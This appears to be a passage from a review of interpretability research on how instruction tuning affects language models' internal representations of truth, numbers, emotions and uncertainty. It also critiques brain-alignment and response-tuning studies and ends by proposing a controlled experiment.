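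For example, suppose the months form a circle in the first two dimensions of a base model and the same circle in the third and fourth dimensions of the tuned model. A probe trained on the base model would fail on the tuned model, wrongly suggesting that tuning had destroyed the circle. A new probe trained on the tuned model would work perfectly, but it wouldn't show that the circle had moved. Representational similarity analysis would also miss the move, because the distances between the months are the same.

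A probe trained before tuning can stay accurate even if tuning partly rotates the best direction for separating true statements from false ones. Suppose the averages for true and false statements are 8 standard deviations apart along the best direction, with the same spread in every direction. A probe 60 degrees from that direction would still separate the averages by 4 standard deviations, enough to classify about 98% of the statements correctly. Researchers should therefore report the cosine between the old and new directions as well as the accuracies.

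The comparison can depend on who wrote the text. In normal use, a chat model reads much of its own output, so testing it only on text by other authors can miss a state that occurs only when it reads its own. But if each model reads only text it wrote, differences between the texts are mixed up with differences between the models. Giving both models the same texts, some by other authors and some by the models, separates the two.

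### Where facts and truth are

Du and colleagues tested whether tuning moves factual knowledge to different places in the network. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", which differ only in their subject. Each prompt began with four labelled examples, so that the base model could also answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They copied the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $i$ from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and recorded

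$$M_{\ell,i} = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}.$$

A high value means this one hidden state carried enough information to push the answer towards "TRUE". Averaging over the pairs in a dataset showed which layers and tokens were influential. The influential tokens were the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base model and the released chat model correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. For the version with only instruction tuning, the lowest correlation with the base model was 0.979. A change would be most likely on the dataset of facts taken from the instruction-tuning data, but the correlations there were above 0.99 for both versions.

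These figures make the maps look more alike than they are. The only difference between the two statements comes after the words "The city of", so the hidden states at those words are identical in both runs, and copying them changes nothing in any model. Du and colleagues also rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and set the lower half of the range to 0, which removes differences among weakly influential locations. Even then, the largest difference at a single location was 0.5 on some datasets. The correlations are good evidence that tuning does not move facts to other layers, but weaker evidence that it leaves each location as important as it was before.

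Copying hidden states between the two models is a stricter test of whether tuning changed the format of the representations. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations still work after tuning and that tuning also develops new ones. These results don't fit the simple view that tuning creates semantic structure, or the view that it changes only how the model answers.

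Du and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for truth in each model. These directions had a high cosine similarity across the base model and both tuned versions of Llama. The researchers also trained probes on five of six datasets and tested them on the sixth. Averaged over the six tests, the base model's probe classified 89.5% of statements correctly from the base model's hidden states and 93.2% from the released chat model's. A probe trained on the chat model's hidden states scored 92.7% on that model, so the base model's probe worked at least as well there.

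Most of the improvement from 89.5% to 93.2% came from statements about which country a city is in. For these statements, the same base-model probe scored 81.1% on the base model and 95.9% on the chat model. Tuning seems to have moved true and false statements further apart along an existing direction, or reduced the variation within each group. The version with only instruction tuning reached 85.3% on the city statements, so most of the gain on them appeared only in the released model, which had a different post-training recipe.

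Adding the base model's truth direction to the tuned models' hidden states also switched their answers about as well as adding the tuned models' own directions. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch, the effects differed by at most 0.04.

Du and colleagues read the direction from the last token of a prompt whose next word is "TRUE" or "FALSE". Part of it may therefore encode the word the model is about to produce, rather than a judgement that would also be present when the model reads a statement in ordinary text. If so, the continuity is less surprising, because there is little reason for tuning to change how a model prepares to output a common word.

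Refusal is a contrasting case. The base model's refusal direction made the Llama chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while the chat model's own direction made it refuse all of them.

### Numbers the base model cannot compare

A model can keep the same geometry while its behaviour changes almost completely. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, put the numbers 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged each number's hidden states over four sentences. The distances between numbers $x_i$ and $x_j$ were then compared with two predictions:

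$$|\log x_i - \log x_j| \quad \text{and} \quad |\log x_i - \log x_j| + b_{ij}.$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is 1 if one number has a single digit and the other has two, and 0 otherwise. In both the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, the second prediction fitted better at all 17 layers chosen for the main analysis. Its best rank correlation with the measured distances was 0.956 in the base model and 0.940 in the tuned one. The step from 9 to 10 was longer than an ordinary step in both models, by a factor of 1.71 in the base model and 1.57 in the tuned one.

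Both correlations compare a model's distances with the prediction, not with the other model's distances. Two sets of distances that correlate with the same prediction at 0.956 and 0.940 must correlate with each other at 0.80 or more, but they need not be identical.

The tuned model correctly identified the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time. The base model performed at chance because it tended to choose the same answer position regardless of the numbers. Cacioli describes this as a dissociation between the structure of a model's representations and its competence. That may be right, but the task suited the tuned model better. The base model had no chat template, and it might have done better with worked examples like those Du and colleagues supplied.

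The base model's answers did contain a faint trace of the structure. Although its choices were useless, the scores of its two options differed more for pairs on opposite sides of 10 (0.075) than for pairs on the same side (0.061). In the tuned model, the differences were 8.39 and 7.77, more than a hundred times as large. This fits elicitation, because tuning made the model answer decisively while leaving the geometry much as it was.

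The extra distance at 10 depends on the number of digits, so it is not good evidence of semantic structure by itself. Cacioli found no comparable boundary between hot and cold temperatures, which differ in meaning but not in number of digits. The tuned Llama also couldn't reliably classify numbers as one-digit or two-digit. The arrangement by size is more semantic, and it fits the first prediction at up to 0.927 in the base model and 0.921 in the tuned one.

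### Emotions in three pairs of models

Keeman compared three base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning changed how the models arranged emotions, but in opposite ways in the two larger pairs. The table gives silhouettes for all six models, including those given earlier for Llama-3-8B, with texts grouped either by emotion or by kind (with or without emotion words). Keeman measured the geometry at the layer where a probe did best, and the table lists that layer for texts with emotion words.

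| Model | Best probe layer | Silhouette by emotion | Silhouette by kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 12 of 16 | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 11 of 16 | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18 of 32 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 32 of 32 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 33 of 42 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 22 of 42 | 0.038 | 0.133 |

In Llama-3-8B, tuning seems to shift the main grouping from kind of text to emotion. It seems to do the reverse in Gemma-2-9B, and little changes in the smallest model. Keeman suggests that Gemma may have acquired in pretraining the grouping by emotion that Llama acquires only in tuning.

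Layer depth may be a simpler explanation. In both larger pairs, the version with the higher emotion silhouette also has the deeper best probe layer. In the smallest pair, both the layers and the silhouettes are almost the same. If Keeman measured the silhouettes at these layers, depth could explain the whole pattern. Three pairs are too few to establish this, but the choice of layer was fairly arbitrary, because probes on these texts were almost perfect at the best layers of all six models.

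The tuned Llama's last layer is a particularly awkward place to measure how the model organises emotions. Keeman's prompt asks the model to classify the emotion, and the hidden state comes from the colon just before the answer. At the last layer, this state determines the probabilities of the next token. If a model is about to give the same label to a scene and to a text that names the emotion, the two hidden states should be close together for that reason alone. The higher silhouette may therefore show that the tuned model has settled on an answer, not that it organises emotions differently while it reads.

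Other results from the same study suggest that tuning changed little of the information a probe can use. On the scenes without emotion words, the AUROC for distinguishing eight emotions went from 0.988 to 0.981 in Llama-3-8B, from 0.989 to 0.987 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.954 to 0.933 in the smallest model. Keeman also trained probes on the texts with emotion words and tested them on the scenes. For Llama-3-8B, the transfer score was 0.927 before tuning and 0.925 after. It should probably have risen if tuning had made the model represent an emotion more similarly across the two kinds of text.

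The evidence for reorganisation in Llama also includes a comparison of cosines. In the tuned model, pairs of texts of different kinds had an average cosine of 0.887 if they shared an emotion and 0.780 if they did not, a gap of 0.107. Keeman gives the base model's gap as 0.011 in one place and 0.001 in another. Either way the increase is large, but if the tuned model's hidden states come from the last layer, it may have the same cause as the higher silhouette. Keeman calls the geometric analysis exploratory, which seems right.

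### Other evidence from emotions

Hollowell's experiment with Gemma 2, described earlier, is a better-matched comparison because it used the same text and relative depth for the base and tuned versions. The leading component followed pleasantness about equally well in all six models, so there is little sign that tuning changes the main axis of emotion in this family. Tuning could still tighten or loosen the clusters around that axis.

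*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* applied the method from Sofroniew and colleagues' (2026) study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The correlation with pleasantness was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude, and the correlation with arousal was 0.67 in Gemma and 0.66 in Claude. The leading component accounted for about 27% of the variance in both models. Sorting Gemma's emotions into ten families from 50 random starting points gave an average agreement with Claude's families of 0.66, where 1 means identical, which is nearly as high as the agreement of 0.69 between Gemma's own sortings.

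A base model can therefore have much the same emotion geometry as a chat model from another company. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the two models also differ in architecture and training data. The difference between 0.72 and 0.81 is within sampling error for the 45 rated emotions.

As in Hollowell's related check, the fixed token vectors already contain much of this structure. Similarities between emotions computed from these vectors had a cosine of 0.88 with those computed at layer 31. But the vectors' correlation with arousal was only 0.18, so the layers must supply most of that axis. The model had no instruction tuning, so the agreement on arousal is the more informative evidence that pretraining can build emotional structure beyond the token vectors.

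According to the replication paper, Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude's base model with the tuned one. They applied the tuned model's emotion vectors to the base model and measured how strongly each model activated along them. The patterns correlated at 0.83 on neutral scenarios and 0.67 on challenging ones, which corresponds to 69% and 45% shared variance. The emotional response to challenging scenarios therefore changed considerably.

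This comparison used only the tuned model's vectors and assumed that tuning had not changed the directions that represent emotions. If tuning had rotated some of those directions, these vectors would measure the base model's emotions poorly and exaggerate the change. If the directions had stayed the same, the drop on challenging scenarios would mean that the tuned model responds to them differently. Fitting a second set of vectors to the base model would help distinguish these possibilities.

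### When a model reads its own replies

A tuned model's hidden states can depend on who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this through the uncertainty of a model's predictions, measured by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B answers to the same 20 prompts by itself and by four other chat models. The tuned version had clearly lower entropy on its own answers than on the others, while the base version made almost no distinction. In a test of five chat models, each had its lowest entropy on text that it had written itself.

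The effect depends on the format of the text and the stage of training. In OLMo-3 32B, the effect was essentially absent before tuning. After instruction tuning, it appeared only in text in the assistant's turn. After preference training, it also appeared in the user's turn and in plain text. An experiment that used only plain text would therefore have missed the change from instruction tuning.

G. and Lindsey looked for a corresponding change in the hidden states. They sorted tokens by the entropy of the next prediction, by how surprising the current token was, and by two running averages of entropy. For each quantity, they averaged the hidden states within each range of values, which gave a curve through the space. They first compared a base model reading web text with a tuned model reading its own replies. At matching values, the average cosine between the two models' centred vectors was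 near 0 at all 80 layers.

They also used centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotation. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ contain the centred vectors for the two models, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

A pure rotation would give a value of 1. The measured values were 0.2 to 0.5, so the curves had moved into new directions and kept only some of their shape.

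This comparison changes the model, the format and the author of the text at once. G. and Lindsey therefore ran a control with one tuned model and one chat format, varying only whether the model itself or Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the assistant's turns. The directions for the two kinds of text were nearly as close to perpendicular as in the first comparison, even though the weights were identical. Someone who ran only the first comparison could easily have attributed the whole difference to changed weights.

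The control has weaknesses. Qwen-2.5-3B is a small model, so its replies may differ in quality and style as well as authorship. High-entropy tokens are rare in a tuned model's own replies. For Llama-3.1-70B, nearly all tokens in its own replies had entropy below 1, and the median was 0.02, compared with 1.74 on web text. The averages at higher entropies therefore come from few tokens, and noise in them would lower the cosine. Attributing the dependence on authorship to tuning would also require the base model's hidden states on both sets of replies.

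The rotation affects how the model encodes its uncertainty and surprise, not the meaning of words. The experiment is not evidence that the circle of months or the truth direction also moves when a model reads its own replies, but it is a reason to check, because nearly all the evidence for stable semantic geometry comes from texts that the tuned model did not write.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the main results side by side. Where a study reports only the similarity between two models, the base model has a value of 1 by definition.

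| Study | Models | Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to base map of influential states | 1 | 0.98 or more |
| Du and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy of the base model's truth probe | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Cacioli | Llama-3-8B | Best fit to numerical distance with a boundary at 10 | 0.956 | 0.940 |
| Cacioli | Llama-3-8B | Choosing the larger number | chance | 99.9% or more |
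| Keeman | Llama-3-8B | Silhouette by emotion | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| Keeman | Gemma-2-9B | Silhouette by emotion | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude | Similarity to base activation along emotion vectors | 1 | 0.83 (neutral), 0.67 (challenging) |
| *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* | Gemma 2 27B (base), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (tuned) | Correlation with pleasantness | 0.72 | 0.81 |
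| G. and Lindsey | An 80-layer model, probably Llama-3.1-70B | Cosine with base vectors for entropy and surprise | 1 | near 0 |

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures, because a probe can rely on a few directions while a silhouette score depends on all of them. Suppose two emotions lie at −1 and 1 on one axis, and two kinds of text lie at −2 and 2 on another. With many texts at each of the four points, the silhouette is 0.38 by emotion and 0.76 by kind of text. If tuning moves the two kinds of text to −1 and 1 and leaves the emotion axis alone, both silhouettes become 0.59. The emotion silhouette rises by about half, although the emotions are no farther apart and a probe could separate them perfectly both before and after tuning. In Llama-3-8B, the emotion silhouette also rose and the text silhouette fell, so the change could reflect a weaker distinction between kinds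 of text rather than a stronger representation of emotion.

Differences between model families may also contribute. Xu's directions for analogies changed little during tuning in Qwen models but a good deal in Gemma. But Hollowell found a stable pleasantness axis in Gemma, so the family alone doesn't determine how much changes. Keeman's study has only one pair of models for Gemma and two for Llama, and the layers differ within the two larger pairs, so it can't show that the opposite results come from differences between families.

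The evidence that text matters is more direct. With the same two Claude models and the same emotion vectors, the correlation was lower on challenging scenarios than on neutral ones. In G. and Lindsey's control, changing only the author of the text rotated the directions within a single model. Tuning probably changes a model's representations least for short factual statements, like those of Du and colleagues, since both versions of the model should treat Paris as a city in France.

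The base models represent truth and the size of numbers about as strongly as the tuned ones, which is evidence against the view that tuning creates this structure. For emotions, the probe results also suggest that the structure carries over from the base model, but the silhouettes don't settle whether tuning reorganises it. A better test would use Keeman's texts and calculate both silhouettes at every layer of both versions, using hidden states from the text itself as well as from the position before the answer. If the emotion silhouette in Llama-3-8B still doubled after tuning when compared at the same layers within the text, the case for reorganisation would be much stronger.

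## Separating instruction tuning from what comes with it

Even if the emotion clusters in Llama-3-8B are twice as tight after tuning, learning to follow instructions may not be the cause. A released chat model has also been trained on more text than its base model, with a new style of answer and chat markers, and in most cases it has gone through preference training. Any of these changes could tighten the clusters. To separate their effects, researchers need control models that share some of these changes but not others.

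### Five rival causes

Instruction tuning is extra training, and extra training on almost any text changes a network's weights. A model might also represent medicine in finer detail after tuning because the tuning set contained a lot of medical text. To control for both effects, researchers can train a copy of the base model for the same number of steps on ordinary text about the same subjects.

The answers in a tuning set also tend to be complete, polite and well organised, and another language model often wrote them. Training on the answers alone keeps this style and removes the instructions. Another option is to pair each instruction with the answer to a different one. The model then trains on the same words but can't learn which answer fits which instruction.

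Giving both models the same input removes any effect of chat markers during a test. The markers may also matter during training, because they usually name a user and an assistant, and a base model has already learned from ordinary text what an assistant does. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated their experiments with the meaningless labels A and B and reached the same conclusions.

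To exclude preference training and reinforcement learning, researchers can test a version that has had only instruction tuning, as Du and colleagues did.

Instruction data in the pretraining text causes the opposite problem by making the base model more like the tuned one, which hides some of what tuning contributes. Xu suspects this happened with Qwen but not with Gemma. Researchers can control for it by using a base model whose training data is known. Hewitt and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-7B, whose training data they did not know, and on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers did not intentionally include any instruction data. Some probably got in anyway, since the web contains many exam papers and advice columns.

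### Brain scans and 25 models

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out what tuning does to hidden states by comparing them with human brain activity. It tested 8 base models and 17 tuned versions of them, ranging from 77 million to 33 billion parameters. The brain recordings came from earlier fMRI experiments, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In one dataset, people read short passages sentence by sentence. In another, five people listened to stories, and in another, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at two words per second.

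The models received the same texts. For each layer, Aw and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts brain activity $B$ from the hidden states $H$, and scored it on recordings left out of the fitting:

$$\text{brain alignment} = \text{corr}(B, \hat{B}), \qquad \hat{B} = HW.$$

They kept the score of the best layer. On average, tuning raised the score by 6.2%, with gains of 6.9%, 8.0% and 3.8% on the three datasets. These gains are relative, and the absolute changes are small. For example, LLaMA-13B scored 0.220 and its tuned version Vicuna-13B scored 0.229.

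The average also hides a large difference between model families. The appendix gives every model's score, from which one can calculate the mean change for each family:

| Family | Task in pretraining | Tuned versions | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Filling in missing passages | 12 | +7.5% |
| LLaMA | Next-token prediction | 5 | +2.2% |
| GPT-2 | Next-token prediction | 4 | −2.3% |

Aw and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models but left them out of the 25 in the main analysis because, even after tuning, they performed close to random on tests of knowledge and reasoning. That is defensible if the aim is to study models that have learned to follow instructions. But T5 models don't learn by next-token prediction, so they provide little evidence about the two-stage recipe. Across the nine tuned versions of LLaMA and GPT-2, the mean change is only about 0.2%.

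Part of the T5 gain also depends on a single base model, T5-large. It scored 0.141, below the 0.162 of the smaller T5-base, and its two tuned versions gained 17% and 26%. Without those two, the mean gain over the remaining 15 tuned models falls to about 4%. Both tuned versions of the largest T5 model scored between 2% and 3% lower than their base model.

It is also unclear whether the T5 base models had already been trained on supervised tasks. Aw and colleagues write that they had, which would make them a poor baseline for this comparison. However, their appendix links to T5 version 1.1, which Google trained without those tasks, so the models may be a better baseline than that description suggests.

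### Gains near the ceiling

Aw and colleagues suggest that some larger models improved little because they were already close to the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score any model could reach given how noisy the recordings are. The average ceiling was 0.224, and LLaMA-7B scored 0.226 before tuning.

The individual datasets partly support this. On the recordings of people listening to stories, the LLaMA models were well below the ceiling, and four of their five tuned versions gained between 7% and 12%. But this dataset has only five participants, so its scores are noisy. The ceiling can't explain the GPT-2 results, because all four base models were below it on all three datasets and still scored slightly lower after tuning.

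Newer models gave mixed results. Aw and colleagues compared two sizes each of Gemma and LLaMA-2 before and after tuning, using linear regression, centred kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis. Scores rose in 8 of the 12 comparisons, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1. By the original measure, two of the four models improved. Aw and colleagues describe this as a similar trend, which seems to overstate the similarity.

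The gain doesn't seem to come from preference training. Only one model in the study, StableVicuna-13B, was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is a further trained version of Vicuna-13B, and it scored 0.225, slightly lower than Vicuna's 0.229.

Aw and colleagues also tested whether tuning makes a model's predictions more like human reading. They correlated each word's surprisal, a measure of how improbable it was under the model, with how long 179 people took to read it. For half of the models, tuning left the correlation unchanged or lowered it. In T5-base it fell from 0.333 to 0.152 after tuning on Flan, a large collection of tasks with instructions, while none of the LLaMA versions changed by more than 0.012. Tuning therefore didn't make the models more human-like readers in general. This is consistent with the brain results, because surprisal is computed from a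 model's output probabilities and brain alignment from its hidden states.

### The copy without instructions

The 6.2% gain could come from any of the rival causes, so Aw and colleagues tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B themselves. They tuned the first on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that each contain an instruction, sometimes an additional input, and an answer. They tuned the second in the same way but deleted the instruction from every example. Brain alignment rose during training in both copies but stayed lower in the copy trained without instructions. Aw and colleagues conclude that the gain comes partly from the additional training data and partly from learning to follow instructions.

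The experiment controls well for the answers and their style, because both copies learned from the same answers. But deleting the instruction does not remove all the information about the task. In one example, the instruction asks for a short paragraph about a topic, the input gives the topic as the importance of renewable energy, and the answer is the paragraph. Without the instruction, the model still learns to respond to a topic with a paragraph about it. The second copy also read less text, and the comparison covers only one model and one tuning set. The evidence that the training data helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that the instructions did.

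### Later comparisons with the brain

Later studies differ on whether tuning helps. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) tested 14 open models and reports that instruction tuning substantially improves the match with fMRI recordings. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) found an improvement in Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and video as well as text. The base and tuned versions received the same instruction, "Describe the video", so neither the architecture nor the input can explain the difference. However, only the tuned version has learned to follow such an instruction. The gain may come from preparing a description, and might disappear if both versions received the video without an instruction.

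The main evidence against an effect of instruction tuning comes from *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They compared base LLaMA models of four sizes, and tuned versions of the two smaller ones, with fMRI recordings from 50 people and eye movements from 51 as they read five English science articles. Larger models matched both kinds of data better, but tuned models did no better than base models of the same size. They found the same result for people listening to a Chinese audiobook, using LLaMA3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

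Gao and colleagues also checked that tuning had changed the models at all. They put an instruction, such as a request to translate the sentence into German, in front of each sentence and measured how much this changed the attention among the sentence's own words. Attention changed more in the tuned models than in the base models. Five random words in front of the sentence produced no such difference, so the tuned models weren't more sensitive to just any added text. Tuning seems to have affected how the models process instructions and to have had little effect on how they process ordinary text.

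Aw and colleagues predicted brain activity from hidden states, but Gao and colleagues used attention weights, so their study is not a direct replication. Attention weights describe which earlier words a model draws on, but not what information it takes from them. Tuning could rearrange the hidden states by meaning and leave the attention weights much the same. Both studies could therefore be right, although the small gains Aw and colleagues found for LLaMA make a large effect unlikely.

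Other kinds of training can also produce a good match with the brain. *Correlating instruction-tuning (in multimodal models) with vision-language processing (in the brain)* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models matched brain activity about as well as CLIP, an image-and-text model without instruction tuning. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a version of Llama trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments. Centaur's hidden states predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in 94 people making repeated choices. A gain in brain alignment after instruction tuning is therefore weak evidence that the instructions mattered. The effect of model size on brain alignment is better established, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports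 it.

### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues studied behaviour, asking how much of instruction tuning they could remove and still get a model that follows instructions. They started with response tuning, the training on answers alone described earlier. They tuned one model on only the answers from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, and another on the same examples with the instructions included. A language model then compared the two models' responses. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two models were equally good.

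The response-tuned version of Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. The figures for OLMo were 43.7% and 4.7%, so instruction data in pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Answers that start by repeating the question could teach the model what the question was, but fewer than 10% of the LIMA answers do this, and removing these openings hardly changed the result for OLMo.

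A base model must therefore already have some way of matching answers to instructions. To measure it, Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gives an instruction's own answer $a$ a higher probability than the answer $a'$ to a random other instruction:

$$p(a \mid q) > p(a' \mid q).$$

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the base version of Llama-2-7B and 77.4% in the tuned version. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. So tuning didn't improve the matching. It changed how probable good answers were compared with all other continuations of the text.

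But this matching test is easy. A question about tiramisu probably has many more words related to those in a tiramisu recipe than to those in the answer to a random other question, so word co-occurrence might be enough to do quite well. Comparing the right answer with a wrong one on the same topic would be more informative about semantic structure.

### One narrow task, or three rules

Response tuning still shows the model good answers to a wide range of questions. To remove that as well, Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on a single kind of task and then tested them on general instructions. The table gives the win rates against the LIMA-tuned models.

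| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only on poems could explain in prose how the US states got their names. The model tuned on mathematics also answered most ordinary questions normally, but it often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how its training data marks results. The exception was the model tuned on chess, which responded to almost everything with a list of moves.

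Hewitt and colleagues then dispensed with training altogether. They wrote a small model by hand, consisting of three rules, and multiplied its probabilities by those of the base model:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x).$$

The rules make an answer more likely to end as it gets longer, penalise words it has already used, and change the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. For example, "I" and "should" become less likely, because the base model often used them to begin a refusal. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the comparisons. Leaving out any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

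The rules don't change the base model's weights, so when the combined model reads a given text, its hidden states are exactly those of the base model. A model can therefore go from hardly ever giving an acceptable answer to doing so fairly often with no change in its semantic structure. Better behaviour after tuning is thus not evidence that the geometry has improved.

The rules still produce a much worse assistant than ordinary tuning does. Hewitt and colleagues also adjusted the rules by hand until they worked well on a set of practice questions, so the rules reflect some knowledge of what good answers require. The experiment shows that a base model needs very little added to follow instructions at a basic level, though it may need more to follow them well.

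In their ablation, Aw and colleagues assume that only the copy trained with instructions learned to follow them. Given how well response tuning works, the other copy probably did too. If so, the difference between the copies can't measure the effect of instruction following, and instruction following could even explain part of the similar rise in both. Testing whether both copies follow instructions would have helped settle this.

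### What tuning adds to the hidden states

Ordinary tuning may change more than it needs to. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) tuned Llama 2-7B with instructions on more than 60 language tasks. They also tuned a separate control model on each task alone. They then used centred kernel alignment to compare each control's hidden states with those of the base model and the multi-task model.

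For sentiment, paraphrase and common-sense questions, the base model was already similar to the controls. It was much less similar for translation, summarisation and reading comprehension, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction is not enough to encode these tasks. After tuning on all the tasks, the model closely resembled every control from layer 10 to layer 15 and remained fairly similar to them in the later layers. In layers 1 to 9, it was often less similar to the controls than the base model was.

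These results show that tuning changes the hidden states considerably in the middle and later layers, but they are weaker evidence about what the base model lacks. Zhao and colleagues read the hidden states from the last token of the instruction, so the states may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, as in Keeman's study. A base model may understand a passage well enough to translate it without being about to translate it.

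The multi-task model and the controls may also be similar mostly because they all learned to answer instructions, regardless of the task. Comparing the multi-task model's hidden states on each task with those of a control tuned on a different task would show how much of the similarity is specific to the task.

### Tuning a network with no pretraining

If tuning only unlocks what pretraining has taught, it should achieve nothing on a network without pretraining. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested this prediction in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*. They trained randomly initialized networks with the Qwen-2.5 architecture at four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each network was trained on questions with worked answers, either about 3.2 million from mathematics or about 2.6 million from programming. Training ran for 50,000 steps, or roughly 100 billion tokens.

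For comparison, they trained the ordinary pretrained Qwen models on the same data, along with networks pretrained on 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of the amount used for Qwen. The table shows the percentage of problems the largest models solved, averaged over attempts. The mathematics and programming scores come from separate models, each trained on the data for its subject.

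| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | Mathematics competitions | LiveCodeBench V5 (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining, no tuning | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Tuning from random weights | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Brief pretraining, then tuning | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pretraining, then tuning | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

The networks that started from random weights did far better than the untuned base model. Across all sizes and tests, they trailed the models with full pretraining by 9 to 21 percentage points. Brief pretraining closed up to 84% of this gap in the larger models but made the smallest one worse. Hassid and colleagues think it mainly provides a better starting point and some basic language.

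The table's scores for the untuned model use relaxed rules for finding the final answer. Under strict rules, it scored 13.6% on MATH-500. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.2% under strict rules and 61.8% under relaxed ones. Much of the apparent gain from tuning can therefore come from writing the answer in the expected format, which supports elicitation.

The experiment refutes the strong claim that post-training data can't teach new abilities. But it doesn't show that post-training works by teaching new abilities when a model has already had full pretraining, because the same data may then only reinforce abilities the model already has. The fully pretrained models also learned faster, and made most of their gains in the first half of training.

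The amount of data also matters. LIMA has about a thousand examples, and Alpaca has 52,000. Training on a hundred billion tokens of worked solutions is closer to specialised pretraining, especially since the network learns by predicting the next token of each solution. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' evidence for elicitation concerned short programs, and a dataset of this size would count as an extremely long program, so the two sets of results are compatible.

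The networks with random weights may also have benefited indirectly from pretraining. Hassid and colleagues note that tuning sets of this kind often contain answers by other language models, which would themselves have been pretrained. They also kept Qwen's tokenizer, which could carry over some information from the text used to build it.

Hassid and colleagues concede that mathematics and programming are favourable cases because they need little knowledge of the world. Models trained from random weights on one of the two subjects did poorly on the other. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning and measured accuracy rather than geometry. The networks must have developed some useful internal structure to solve these problems, but it is unknown whether they arrange months, emotions or true statements as a pretrained model does.

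### Designing a clean test

None of these experiments both controls for every rival cause and measures semantic structure. An experiment that did both would start with a single pretraining corpus from which the researchers had removed instruction datasets, chat transcripts and text written by chat models. They couldn't remove every answered question without distorting the language, but they could measure how much instruction data matters by training a second base model on the same corpus with a known amount of it mixed in.

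They would then make several copies of the first base model and tune each one differently:

| Tuning data | What a difference from ordinary instruction tuning would reveal |
|---|---|
| Instructions with their own answers | This is ordinary instruction tuning |
| The same instructions and answers, shuffled | The effect of learning which answer fits |
| The same answers without instructions | The effect of having instructions at all |
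| The same content rewritten as articles | The effect of the question-and-answer format |
| Ordinary text on the same subjects | The combined effect of the answers, their style and the instructions |

All copies should train on the same number of scored tokens with the same settings, and the researchers should repeat each run from several random seeds. Shuffling may teach a model to ignore what it reads and thereby damage its geometry, so the copies without instructions are also necessary. Any preference training should come afterwards, and the researchers should save a copy of the model before it begins.

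The researchers would test how well each copy follows instructions, since some copies will learn to follow them without having seen any in training. They would then measure the geometry at every layer, using plain texts that none of the copies has trained on. If the months, emotions and true statements are arranged the same way in all the copies, learning to follow instructions did not produce that arrangement.

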